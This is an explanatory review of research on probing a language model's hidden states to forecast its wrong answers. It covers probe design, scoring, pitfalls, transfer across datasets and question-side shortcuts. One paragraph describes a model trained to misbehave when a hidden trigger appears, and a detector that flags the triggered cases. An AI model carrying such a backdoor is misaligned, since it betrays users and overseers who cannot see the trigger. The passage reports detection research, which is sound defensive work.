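# Probing a language model's hidden states to predict its wrong answers

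## What is a hidden-state probe, and how is its forecast tested?

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Its answers are about equally fluent whether they are right or wrong, so the wording often gives a reader little warning of an error. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that takes some of the numbers the model computes internally while processing the question and writing its reply, and turns them into a score for how likely the reply is to be correct. The probe does not change the model.

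*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties of words. Later studies did the same with the internal vectors of translation and language models, for example to test whether a word's part of speech could be recovered from them. A probe for wrong answers is trained the same way, but it predicts whether the model got the question right.

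### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module brings in information from other token positions, and a small neural network called an MLP works on each position separately. Both parts add to the vector and leave what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step (leaving out a normalisation) as

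h after layer l = h after layer l − 1 + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state is the vector h that a language model computes for one token at one layer. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states has 3,584 entries. A 20-token question therefore yields 560 hidden states, or about two million numbers.

In these models, attention runs only from each token to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at a token can't depend on later text. This limits what a probe can find at each point.

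The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the newest token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into output probabilities that sum to 1. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question gives the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes sampling more likely to draw less probable tokens, and temperature zero is equivalent to greedy decoding. The model adds the new token to the text and repeats the computation.

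### Building the probe

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took 60,000 trivia questions from the public dataset TriviaQA and put each one to a model, preceded by three sample questions and answers to set the format. They saved the hidden state at the question's last token, from every second layer in small models and every fourth in large ones. Then they let the model answer at temperature zero, compared its answer with the reference answer, and labelled each saved hidden state 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Finally, they fitted a classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the hidden state and tested it on questions not used in the fitting. Most of the computing went into running the models. Fitting the probe took under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 160 labelled questions were enough for fairly stable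 results.

The labels are specific to one model. If a small model misses a question that a larger one answers correctly, the question gets opposite labels for the two models.

They also depend on what counts as an error. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found 31 different frameworks for the word "hallucination". One restricts it to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Orgad and colleagues use it for every kind of error, including factual mistakes, biased answers and failures of common sense. Probe studies mostly need the broad sense, since comparing an answer with a reference shows that it is wrong but not why. So, unless a study defines it more narrowly, "hallucination" here means any wrong answer the model gives as if it were right. Missing facts, slips in arithmetic and misread questions therefore all get the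 label 0, although they may not leave the same trace in the hidden state.

The classifier is usually linear: it multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. In a logistic probe, the sum then passes through a curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1:

estimated probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the estimates fit the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because the vectors are so long. With 3,584 entries and a few hundred training questions, some set of weights will almost always separate right from wrong perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit on the training questions is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. Belinkov describes a control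 in which researchers train a second probe on randomised labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for more flexible ones, which is one argument for simple probes.

A difference-of-means probe is simpler still. It averages the hidden states of the correctly answered questions, averages those of the others, and uses the line between the two averages:

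w = mean(correct) − mean(incorrect)

score(h) = (h − midpoint)·w / |w|

The midpoint is halfway between the two means, and |w| is the length of w. For example, suppose hidden states have only two entries, with a mean of (2, 1) for correct answers and (0, 1) for incorrect ones. Then w = (2, 0), its length is 2, and the midpoint is (1, 1). If a new question produces the state (1.5, 3), subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.5, 2). The dot product with w is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 1, and dividing by the length of w gives a score of 0.5. The score is positive, so the new state is on the same side of the midpoint as the mean for correct answers.

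The probe ignores the new state's second entry, which can be a mistake. That entry is 3, far from the value of 1 that both means share. Suppose that, within each class, both entries have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. A second entry 2 above its mean then predicts a first entry 1 above its mean, which would be 3 for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one. The observed 1.5 is closer to 1, so the model now looks more likely to answer the new question incorrectly. Unlike the difference of means, a logistic probe can learn weights that make this adjustment.

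On real models the adjustment can improve detection considerably. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared the two probes on three models and three datasets, using texts that came in factual and hallucinated versions. Measured by AUROC, a ranking score for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the difference of means averaged 0.834 and a logistic probe with a strong penalty averaged 0.952. When they removed the difference between the means from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499. This drop is not very informative, because a linear probe has no signal to use once the two class means coincide. The models also processed finished texts rather than writing their own answers, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well a probe forecasts a model's own mistakes.

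### Where in the text to take the hidden state

A question-only probe uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. That state can reflect the topic, the difficulty, and whatever the model has retrieved about the people or places in the question, but not the answer the model goes on to generate. This is no barrier in principle under greedy decoding, because the question already determines the answer. But sampling can produce different answers to the same question, and the probe can't distinguish between them. If a model answers a question ten times and is right seven times, all ten answers follow from the same hidden state and receive the same score, so the best the probe can do is output 0.7. Orgad and colleagues raise this as an objection to probing the prompt. The advantage of a question-only probe is that it gives a score before the model spends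 compute generating an answer.

Partway through a response, the hidden state also reflects the reasoning so far, including any mistakes, so it can differ between two attempts at the same question. It cannot reflect mistakes that have not happened yet. Testing a forecast at this point is risky because the text may already contain the answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) first probed logic answers just before the line marked as the final answer. A later audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may have been checking a finished answer instead of forecasting one. Kirin repeated the test on the first 48 tokens, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer.

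An answer-token probe reads the hidden state at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Orgad and colleagues call these the exact answer tokens. By this point the hidden state can reflect both the question and the chosen answer. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared states from before and after generation on multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, taking the later state at the last token of the whole reply. AUROC was 0.63 before generation and 0.83 after it. They had first fine-tuned the model so that both states would predict correctness, and the fine-tuning accounted for 0.12 of the later figure. The later score can still be used to keep a wrong answer from reaching the user, but only after the model has generated it.

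The probe has no access to the reference answer at any reading point. If a model has learned a falsehood thoroughly, its hidden states may look the same as they do for a fact.

### Scoring the forecast

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. That makes six pairs:

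| | Wrong answer, 0.6 | Wrong answer, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, 0.9 | in order | in order |
| Correct answer, 0.7 | in order | in order |
| Correct answer, 0.4 | out of order | in order |

Five of the six are in order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, although the predicted chance that the probe's top-scored answer is right falls to 9%. This is why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues can use AUROC for difference-of-means scores, which are distances along a line rather than probabilities.

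Calibration is a separate requirement that a probe's scores match how often the answers are correct. About 80% of the answers that score 0.8, for example, should be right. A calibrated probe can still be useless for ranking. In the example three of five answers are correct, so a probe that gave every answer 0.6 would be calibrated on this set and have an AUROC of 0.5. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) compares the correctness rate that a probe predicts with the actual rate among the finished answers, and reports a reasonable match.

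Whether a probe needs to rank answers well or give calibrated probabilities depends on its use. Sending the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to a human requires only a good ranking, but a rule such as "withhold any answer with less than an even chance of being right" requires calibrated probabilities. Alkiek and colleagues wanted to set thresholds of the second kind, so they calibrated their logistic scores with isotonic regression, which maps raw scores to the observed share of correct answers using a step function that never decreases. They fitted this function on a development set separate from the training and test questions.

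### What distorts the result

A probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong, so marking errors affect what it learns. Automatic marking often looks for an exact match with the reference and can fail a correct answer in unexpected wording. Length limits can also make the labels misleading. In one of Kirin's tests on school mathematics, 60.6% of answers counted as correct when the model could write 224 tokens; with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the marking program could parse were correct. Many of the original "errors" were unfinished solutions, and a probe trained on those labels would have learned partly to predict long solutions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted the refusal "I don't know" as wrong, while Orgad and colleagues left refusals out. Counting "I don't know" as wrong probably makes the probe's task easier, since those answers were at the extreme low end of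 its scores.

Forecasts are also hard to test when one class is much larger than the other. If a model is right 95% of the time, forecasting "correct" for every question is 95% accurate but useless. That forecast has an AUROC of 0.5, the score for random guessing, but AUROC becomes unreliable when one class is small. On an early set of logic questions, Kirin found that hidden states improved AUROC by 0.141 over simple features of the text. The test set held only about 19 wrong answers, so the 95% interval ran from 0.004, almost no gain, to 0.290, a very large one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing datasets on which their models got a good share of questions right and a good share wrong.

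Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. Trying 28 layers at five token positions produces 140 probes, and the best of their 140 test scores is partly due to luck. To avoid this bias, researchers can choose the probe using data outside the test set. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions for this step alone, while Lee and colleagues used cross-validation within the training data. Lee and colleagues found that the best layer was 14, 16 or 18, depending on the model. Always using the middle layer lowered AUROC by only about 0.01, but they had thousands of examples per dataset. With a few hundred, luck can affect the scores more.

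Related examples can also end up in both the training and test data. Kirin reports that this inflated results in an earlier paper, where several rows came from each source item and were split at random. Splitting by question prevents this. A single split can still give an unusually good result by chance, so *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* averages the probe's result over 50 random splits. The 2026 study uses 444 programming tasks and saves one vector of 2,560 numbers per layer for each task. It also compares the probe with a forecast from prompt length alone, because prompt length predicts correctness better than chance.

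### Decodable does not mean used

If a probe passes all of these tests, the hidden state contains information that correlates with correctness, but the tests don't show whether the model uses it. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing. The probe is trained separately from the model, and later layers may never use the information it finds.

One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to erase that information and see what changes. Barez and colleagues describe the usual method, which subtracts from the hidden state its component along the probe's direction w. In the two-entry example, this turns (1.5, 3) into (0, 3). Belinkov reports that when Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a language model this way, losing a property that a probe could decode well did not always hurt the model much. Even if the erasure does no harm,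 the model may still use the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

The other way is to add a multiple of w to the hidden state, which is called steering, and see whether wrong answers become right. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried this on seven models with trivia questions, at six strengths each, and corrected no wrong answers. They suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that changing the hidden state at one layer and one position may be too crude. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched more widely in a tiny model that they had trained on arithmetic puzzles. Probes reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning, but no direction they tried consistently improved the model, including directions optimised to do so.

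*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Steering along a learned correctness direction had a statistically significant effect on 617 held-out questions, while steering along random and orthogonal directions did not. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which focuses on popular misconceptions, and the grading relied on word overlap. The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. A model may have learned both the true and the false answer to a question about a misconception, and steering could change which one it gives. But if the model never learned the fact, steering along a direction that marks its absence cannot supply it.

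A probe can forecast wrong answers from a signal that the model itself does not use. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model trained to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in its input. A difference-of-means detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, though its builders had fitted it on question-and-answer pairs that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. For a forecast to hold up, the signal must stay correlated with correctness when the questions change. A probe that relies on something incidental, such as the length of the prompt, can lose its accuracy once that feature no longer correlates with correctness.

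## Can a model's reading of the question tell whether it will answer correctly?

For factual questions, a model's hidden states from before the first answer token often predict correctness well above chance. The earliest large experiment on this dates from 2022. It is less clear how well these predictions carry over to new kinds of question, and whether they outperform simpler methods, such as asking the model how confident it is.

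### P(IK) in 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. P(IK) is the chance that an answer sampled at temperature 1 will be correct, so it can be high even when the model doesn't know the answer. For example, a model that names random numbers when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four.

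The labels came from the model's own answers. For each TriviaQA question, the team sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". Over those 30 copies, an estimate p has the loss

−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 20/30, the share of correct answers.

The estimate came from a value head, an extra output that the team attached to the model and read at the question's last token. They fine-tuned the whole model together with the head, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe. The result shows what a model can learn to predict from a question, but the information may not have been easy to extract before the fine-tuning.

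The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions, with good calibration. Kadavath and colleagues then applied the same estimate, still trained only on trivia, to other tasks. AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K (school math word problems) and 0.606 on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage.

Calibration transferred much less well. On LAMBADA, the scores were uniformly low. On arithmetic, the ranking was excellent but the probabilities were not. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.194, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would get 0.25. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data reduced the Brier score to 0.042.

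P(IK) also rose when the prompt included helpful documents, although the training questions came without any. The estimate for "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Relevant articles also raised the average over TriviaQA questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones.

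A score that only tracked how familiar the topic seemed might also rise, since any text about rodeo makes the topic less obscure. Hints for GSM8K problems are a better test. P(IK) generally rose as the models saw more of a correct solution. It was lower for solutions that led to a wrong answer, though these partly misled the models, and hints written for a different problem reduced it. So P(IK) depended at least partly on whether the added text was useful.

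Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) only measures how hard a question is for any model, by comparing two models with different pretraining data. Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions that only it answered correctly, but the difference was small, about 0.06.

### Unanswerable questions, names and other tasks

Later studies left the model unchanged and trained a separate classifier on its hidden states. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models questions paired with passages, some of which did not contain the answer. They trained a logistic classifier on 800 examples per dataset, using the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token, one step later than the state a question-only probe would use.

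The models usually answered unanswerable questions anyway. On questions that people had typed into Google, the 20-billion-parameter model Flan-UL2 rarely declined to answer. If declining counts as flagging a question as unanswerable, the model had an F1 score of 13.8 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions flagged with the share of flags that are correct.) The classifier, which used the model's hidden states, scored 87.3. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the model's own score rose to 83.9, so most of the gap between the two scores came from how the researchers had worded the prompt.

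Slobodkin and colleagues also found that the model used this information. After they erased everything a linear classifier could recover about answerability from Flan-UL2's first-token state, the model's own F1 on one dataset fell from 50.1 to 31.2. But this signal has limited use for predicting errors, because whether a passage contains an answer doesn't depend on the model, and a model can still get an answerable question wrong.

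Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, predicted a model's accuracy before it read any question. They gave the model the words "This document describes" and the name of a person, place or work, then averaged the hidden states at the end of the name from three layers about three-quarters of the way up. A probe called KEEN used that average to predict what share of common questions about the subject the model would answer correctly.

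The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy, depending on the model. The entity's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, had a correlation of at most 0.32. Raw page views are probably a weak baseline, because a few famous names have enormous counts. When the researchers used a logarithm of the counts, popularity predicted accuracy almost as well as the probe in one test, on biographies written by the model Vicuna 13B (0.65 against 0.66).

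Fine-tuning LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about an entity raised its accuracy on that entity by 0.16 on average and the entity's KEEN score by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, as often happens after narrow training, but their KEEN scores barely changed. Among 85 entities that showed this mismatch, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

When Gottesman and Geva copied the entity's hidden states past the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its old level, so the facts were still there. A probe on the name can therefore miss an error that arises later, when the model fails to retrieve a fact that its hidden state contains. KEEN also can't identify which fact is missing. It may predict 55% accuracy on Napoleon without indicating that the model can't name his military academy.

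*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covered 15 kinds of task, including translation, summarisation and dialogue. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict poor responses from Llama2-7B's hidden state at the last token of the request, and its accuracy averaged 84.3%. They labelled a response only when three automatic quality measures agreed, so the test probably left out many borderline cases.

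The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on question answering was 73.3% accurate on new question-answering datasets and 65.1% accurate on translation. One trained on translation was 37.5% accurate on question answering, so reversing its predictions would have made them more accurate. Hidden states from a different model, Mistral-7B, predicted Llama2's errors almost as well as Llama2's own hidden states did (81.0% against 82.6% on question answering), which suggests that much of the signal came from the request itself.

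### One direction, six sets of questions

In a stricter test of transfer, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took the difference-of-means direction they had learned on TriviaQA and applied it, without retraining, to five other question sets. Three were factual: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic gold medal. The other two were GSM8K and a set of plain arithmetic problems, such as 531 times 955. They repeated this for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All the questions required free-form answers, which makes lucky guesses rare.

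They compared the direction with two other forecasts. For stated confidence, they asked each model for a percentage before it answered. For the text baseline, they used a separate OpenAI model to turn each question into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and trained a logistic classifier to predict from it whether the tested model would be right. The classifier had only question-side information, plus the tested model's record on earlier trivia questions. These are the AUROC figures for two of the models:

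| Model | Forecast | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direction | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| | Text baseline | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.528 | 0.558 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direction | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
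| | Text baseline | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.568 | 0.449 | 0.573 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.665 | 0.913 | 0.598 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text baseline beat the direction for five of the six models, the exception being Llama 3.3 70B. A second version of the baseline, built from decision trees, beat the direction for all six (0.853 against 0.826 for the 70B model). So if new questions resemble the training questions, a classifier that doesn't use the model's hidden states can predict its errors at least as well as this direction. A more complex probe than the difference of means might close the gap.

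The ranking reverses on questions from outside TriviaQA. On birth years, cities and arithmetic, the direction beat both text baselines for every model. On medals it beat them for five of six models, losing on Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.586 to 0.622. The decision trees, which had done best on trivia, did worse than the logistic baseline on all three new factual sets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think the text classifiers had learned patterns of wording and topic that hold only within TriviaQA. That is plausible, but it does not show that the direction measures what a particular model knows, because hidden states also contain general information about how hard or obscure a question is.

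The direction failed on GSM8K, where its AUROC ranged from 0.499 to 0.601 across the six models. The text baseline beat it for four of them, but neither that baseline nor stated confidence reached 0.6 for any model. The prompts may be part of the reason. Their worked examples gave only a final number, so the models had to answer multi-step problems without writing out their reasoning, and they got only 11% to 44% right. The result therefore provides little evidence about models that do write out their reasoning. Directions learned on GSM8K itself predicted success there reasonably well, so the hidden states contained some information about success, but the direction that works for trivia did not capture it.

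The direction learned from trivia also transferred best of those tested, though it failed on GSM8K and medals. Directions learned from the narrower sets were mostly at right angles to one another, and some transferred poorly. A probe trained only on medal questions can score well by learning something specific to medals.

A direction can rank questions well on a new dataset even when the cut-off from the old dataset works poorly. If every question about cities scores two units higher than it would on the trivia scale, the order of the city questions stays the same, but nearly all of them may land above a cut-off set on trivia. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the direction from trivia had an AUROC of 0.842 on cities. With the trivia cut-off, its right-or-wrong forecasts were only 51.5% accurate, compared with 76.2% when both direction and cut-off came from cities. On arithmetic, the 70B model's forecasts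 were 52.0% accurate with the trivia direction and cut-off, and 94.3% with both taken from arithmetic. Anyone who wants to block answers below a fixed score will need some labelled questions from the new domain to set that score.

AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer for trivia was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but 76 of 80 in the 70B model. Moving from layer 76 to layer 32 in the 70B model raised AUROC from 0.835 to 0.979 on arithmetic and from 0.499 to 0.625 on GSM8K. These gains depend on knowing which layer works on the new task, so they are not a fair estimate of transfer. They do suggest that using a single layer chosen on trivia understates what the 70B model's hidden states contain.

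Training on 160 trivia questions is enough to find a usable direction, but it took 2,560 to match the results from the full training set of 48,540. Larger models tended to need fewer examples. Training on more trivia questions made no difference on GSM8K.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. These replies were counted as wrong, which partly explains their low scores on the direction, but not why they scored below answers where the model tried and failed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction as a measure of confidence, and individual cases fit that interpretation. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring errors put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. Milne is well known, so a high score is understandable, but a model can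 still get a famous person's birth year wrong.

### Asking the model instead

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage requires no access to hidden states and no training data, so it is the obvious alternative to a probe. In the tests above, stated confidence usually predicted correctness poorly. Llama 3.1 8B's scores were almost exactly 0.5, as they would be if it gave nearly the same percentage for every question. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where stated confidence scored 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the direction.

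Earlier attempts also had little success. Ji and colleagues asked Llama2-7B whether it could answer a request accurately, and it nearly always indicated that it could, even after being shown examples of requests it should turn down. Kadavath and colleagues first trained their models to write P(IK) as a percentage, but switched to the value head after early experiments on new tasks showed no major gains.

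These results may understate what a model can report. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stated confidence changes with the wording of the prompt, while most benchmarks use a single wording. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also used only one. It also matters when the model is asked. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Gemma 3 27B stated its confidence after answering 7,193 TriviaQA questions. The AUROC was 0.74, well above that of the probabilities it had given to its answer tokens. This figure isn't directly comparable with the table, because the model already had an answer to assess, but it is far above the 0.580 that the larger Llama model reached on trivia before answering.

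Newer comparisons mostly favour probes. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with linear probes at their best layer and found that the probes did better in all three domains it tested. At most layers, probes on states from after the solution were better calibrated than probes on states from before it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a probe much better calibrated than the stated confidence of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. That probe used the last token before the answer, when the reasoning was complete, so its advantage can't be attributed to the model's reading of the question alone.

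### Newer models and questions about images

Models released since the 2025 tests also show question-only signals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B's states at the last prompt token, using 784 questions, and the probes outperformed a baseline that counted the words in each question. It also tested whether the probes could separate questions the model would refuse from those it would get wrong, which avoids counting "I don't know" as an error. The signal seems to weaken when a model reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found that AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

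Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, allow the same kind of forecast. Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, collected 10,000 pairs of images and questions from six benchmarks and ran eight open models on them, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4 marked the answers and agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200. The team then trained small neural networks on three kinds of vector, all available before the first answer token:

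- the average output of the vision encoder, the component that processes the image before the language model receives it;
- the language model's hidden state at the last image token;
- its hidden state at the last token of the question, which comes after the image and so can reflect both.

At the final layer, the question-token probes averaged an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.685 for the image-token probes. Probing the vision encoder's output, which contains nothing about the question, gave 0.694. For seven of the eight models, the question-token probe scored between 0.896 and 0.935. The exception was FastVLM-7B, whose question-token probe scored 0.614 and whose image-token probe scored 0.703. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that this model combines image and text differently.

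These scores are higher than most of those for trivia, but the test was easier in one respect, because a probe could get a respectable AUROC just by recognising the type of question. The training and test questions came from the same six benchmarks, and error rates ranged from about 6% to 47% depending on the type. The results by type fit this explanation, since the average AUROC in each of the eight categories was below the overall 0.873. It was 0.863 for questions about attributes such as colour and number, 0.694 for identifying people and places, and 0.456, slightly worse than chance, for video and the order of events. The last figure is rough because that category had only 170 examples in the whole collection.

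Errors were also uncommon, at roughly one answer in ten for many of the models, so even a probe that ranks answers well can flag many correct ones. With the cut-off that gave the best F1, the probe for Gemma 3 12B caught 71% of the hallucinations, but 43% of the answers it flagged were correct. Kogilathota and colleagues chose that cut-off on the same questions they used for the reported results, so performance on new questions would probably be somewhat worse.

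## Does the probe read what the model knows, or only how hard the question is?

Suppose a model gets most science questions right and most history questions wrong. A probe that only distinguishes science from history will predict the model's errors well above chance. Topic, length and difficulty are question-side information, which someone could learn from the question without access to the model. Hidden states contain plenty of this information because the model has just processed the question. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found anything about what this particular model knows.

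The distinction matters in practice because a topic detector can't tell history questions apart. It gives a question about Abraham Lincoln a low score even if the model has learned a lot about him. It also has no basis for scoring questions on topics that were missing from the training questions.

### Shortcuts in the question sets

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes three main patterns in popular question sets that let a probe score well without any information about the model: incomplete answer keys, topic and question format.

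ParaRel is a collection of about 25,000 short factual prompts. For the prompt about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, its answer key lists only "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, but a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A probe trained on such labels can learn to predict an error whenever a question asks for someone's field of work. That pattern comes from the answer key and would disappear if the key listed every correct answer.

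A probe can use a question's topic as a shortcut for predicting errors, even when the answer key is complete. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, tended to get either most or few of the prompts in a ParaRel topic right, so the topic alone predicts many of the labels. Question format can also help the probe, because guessing succeeds more often on some formats than on others. In Mintaka, a set of crowdsourced trivia questions, the same model got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with a numerical answer.

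There are other shortcuts, such as questions whose answers change over time ("How old is Barack Obama?"), and Seo and colleagues expect that some remain undiscovered. They therefore tried to estimate the combined effect of all shortcuts without listing each one.

### Subtracting a text encoder's score

Their estimate is called the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. It comes from sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, about 1/350 of LLaMA's size. sBERT turns each question into a vector that can represent its topic and format, but it is too small to store many facts. Seo and colleagues trained a small neural network on these vectors to predict whether LLaMA would answer correctly. They trained a second network of the same design on LLaMA's own hidden states, taken just before the answer. The AQE is the first network's score, and the rest of the second network's score is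 supposed to come from the model:

model-specific part ≈ probe's score − AQE

The scores are AUROCs multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance. On ParaRel, the probe scored 88.76 and the text encoder 82.61, a difference of 6.15 points. Most of what looked like self-knowledge was therefore available to a small encoder with no access to LLaMA. On Mintaka and three other question sets, the AQE was between 66 and 70.

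ParaRel also allows a stricter test, because its prompts cover 31 topics and the training questions come from only 15. When Seo and colleagues tested on the other 16, the probe's score fell to 70.34 and the text encoder's to 57.55. The difference of 12.79 is about twice as large as before.

| Test for LLaMA-3-8B | Probe | Text encoder (AQE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar topics | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
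| ParaRel, new topics | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |
| Mintaka, original | 77.09 | 66.67 | 10.42 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 72.79 | 61.62 | 11.17 |
| Explain, familiar topics | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 |
| Explain, new topics | 68.55 | 61.89 | 6.66 |

(For the original Mintaka test the paper prints a difference of 8.54, which doesn't match its own two scores.)

The difference does not always grow on new topics. It hardly changed on Mintaka, and it fell by more than half on Explain, where the model has to write a longer explanation of a person, work or event. On Explain, much of what the hidden states added to the text encoder was therefore itself tied to the training topics.

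Seo and colleagues also tested a predictor that can carry little information about the topic. They told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this confidence score reached 69.23 on familiar topics, far below the probe, but 73.12 on new topics, slightly above the probe's 70.34. On Explain, it scored below the probe in both tests. At least for short factual answers, a simple confidence score can generalise better than a classifier with thousands of inputs.

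### Why the difference can grow while the score falls

The difference is larger on ParaRel's new topics, which Seo and colleagues interpret as a sign that probes use more model-specific information when the shortcuts are weaker. But the training topics are the same in both tests, so the probe could not have learned a different strategy. The way the subtraction treats overlapping information can also produce a larger difference.

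Take 100 pairs of questions, each with one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. Suppose a probe that uses only topic orders 60 pairs correctly and has to guess on the other 40. Guessing gets half of those right, so its AUROC is 80. Suppose the hidden state also contains a trace of whether the model has recalled the fact, and a probe that uses only this trace orders 40 pairs correctly and guesses on the other 60, for an AUROC of 70. If 24 pairs can be ordered correctly from either kind of information, a probe that uses both orders 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 pairs correctly and guesses on the remaining 24, for an AUROC of 88.

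| | Topic is informative | Topic is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 80 | 50 |
| Recall trace alone | 70 | 70 |
| Probe with both | 88 | 70 |
| Probe minus text | 8 | 20 |

The recall trace is equally good in both columns, but the difference rises from 8 to 20 because the subtraction counts the 24 shared pairs as coming from the text. AQE relies on the two kinds of information adding up, which they do only when they don't overlap. On real questions they probably overlap a lot, since a model that has learned a lot of science will also recall many individual scientific facts.

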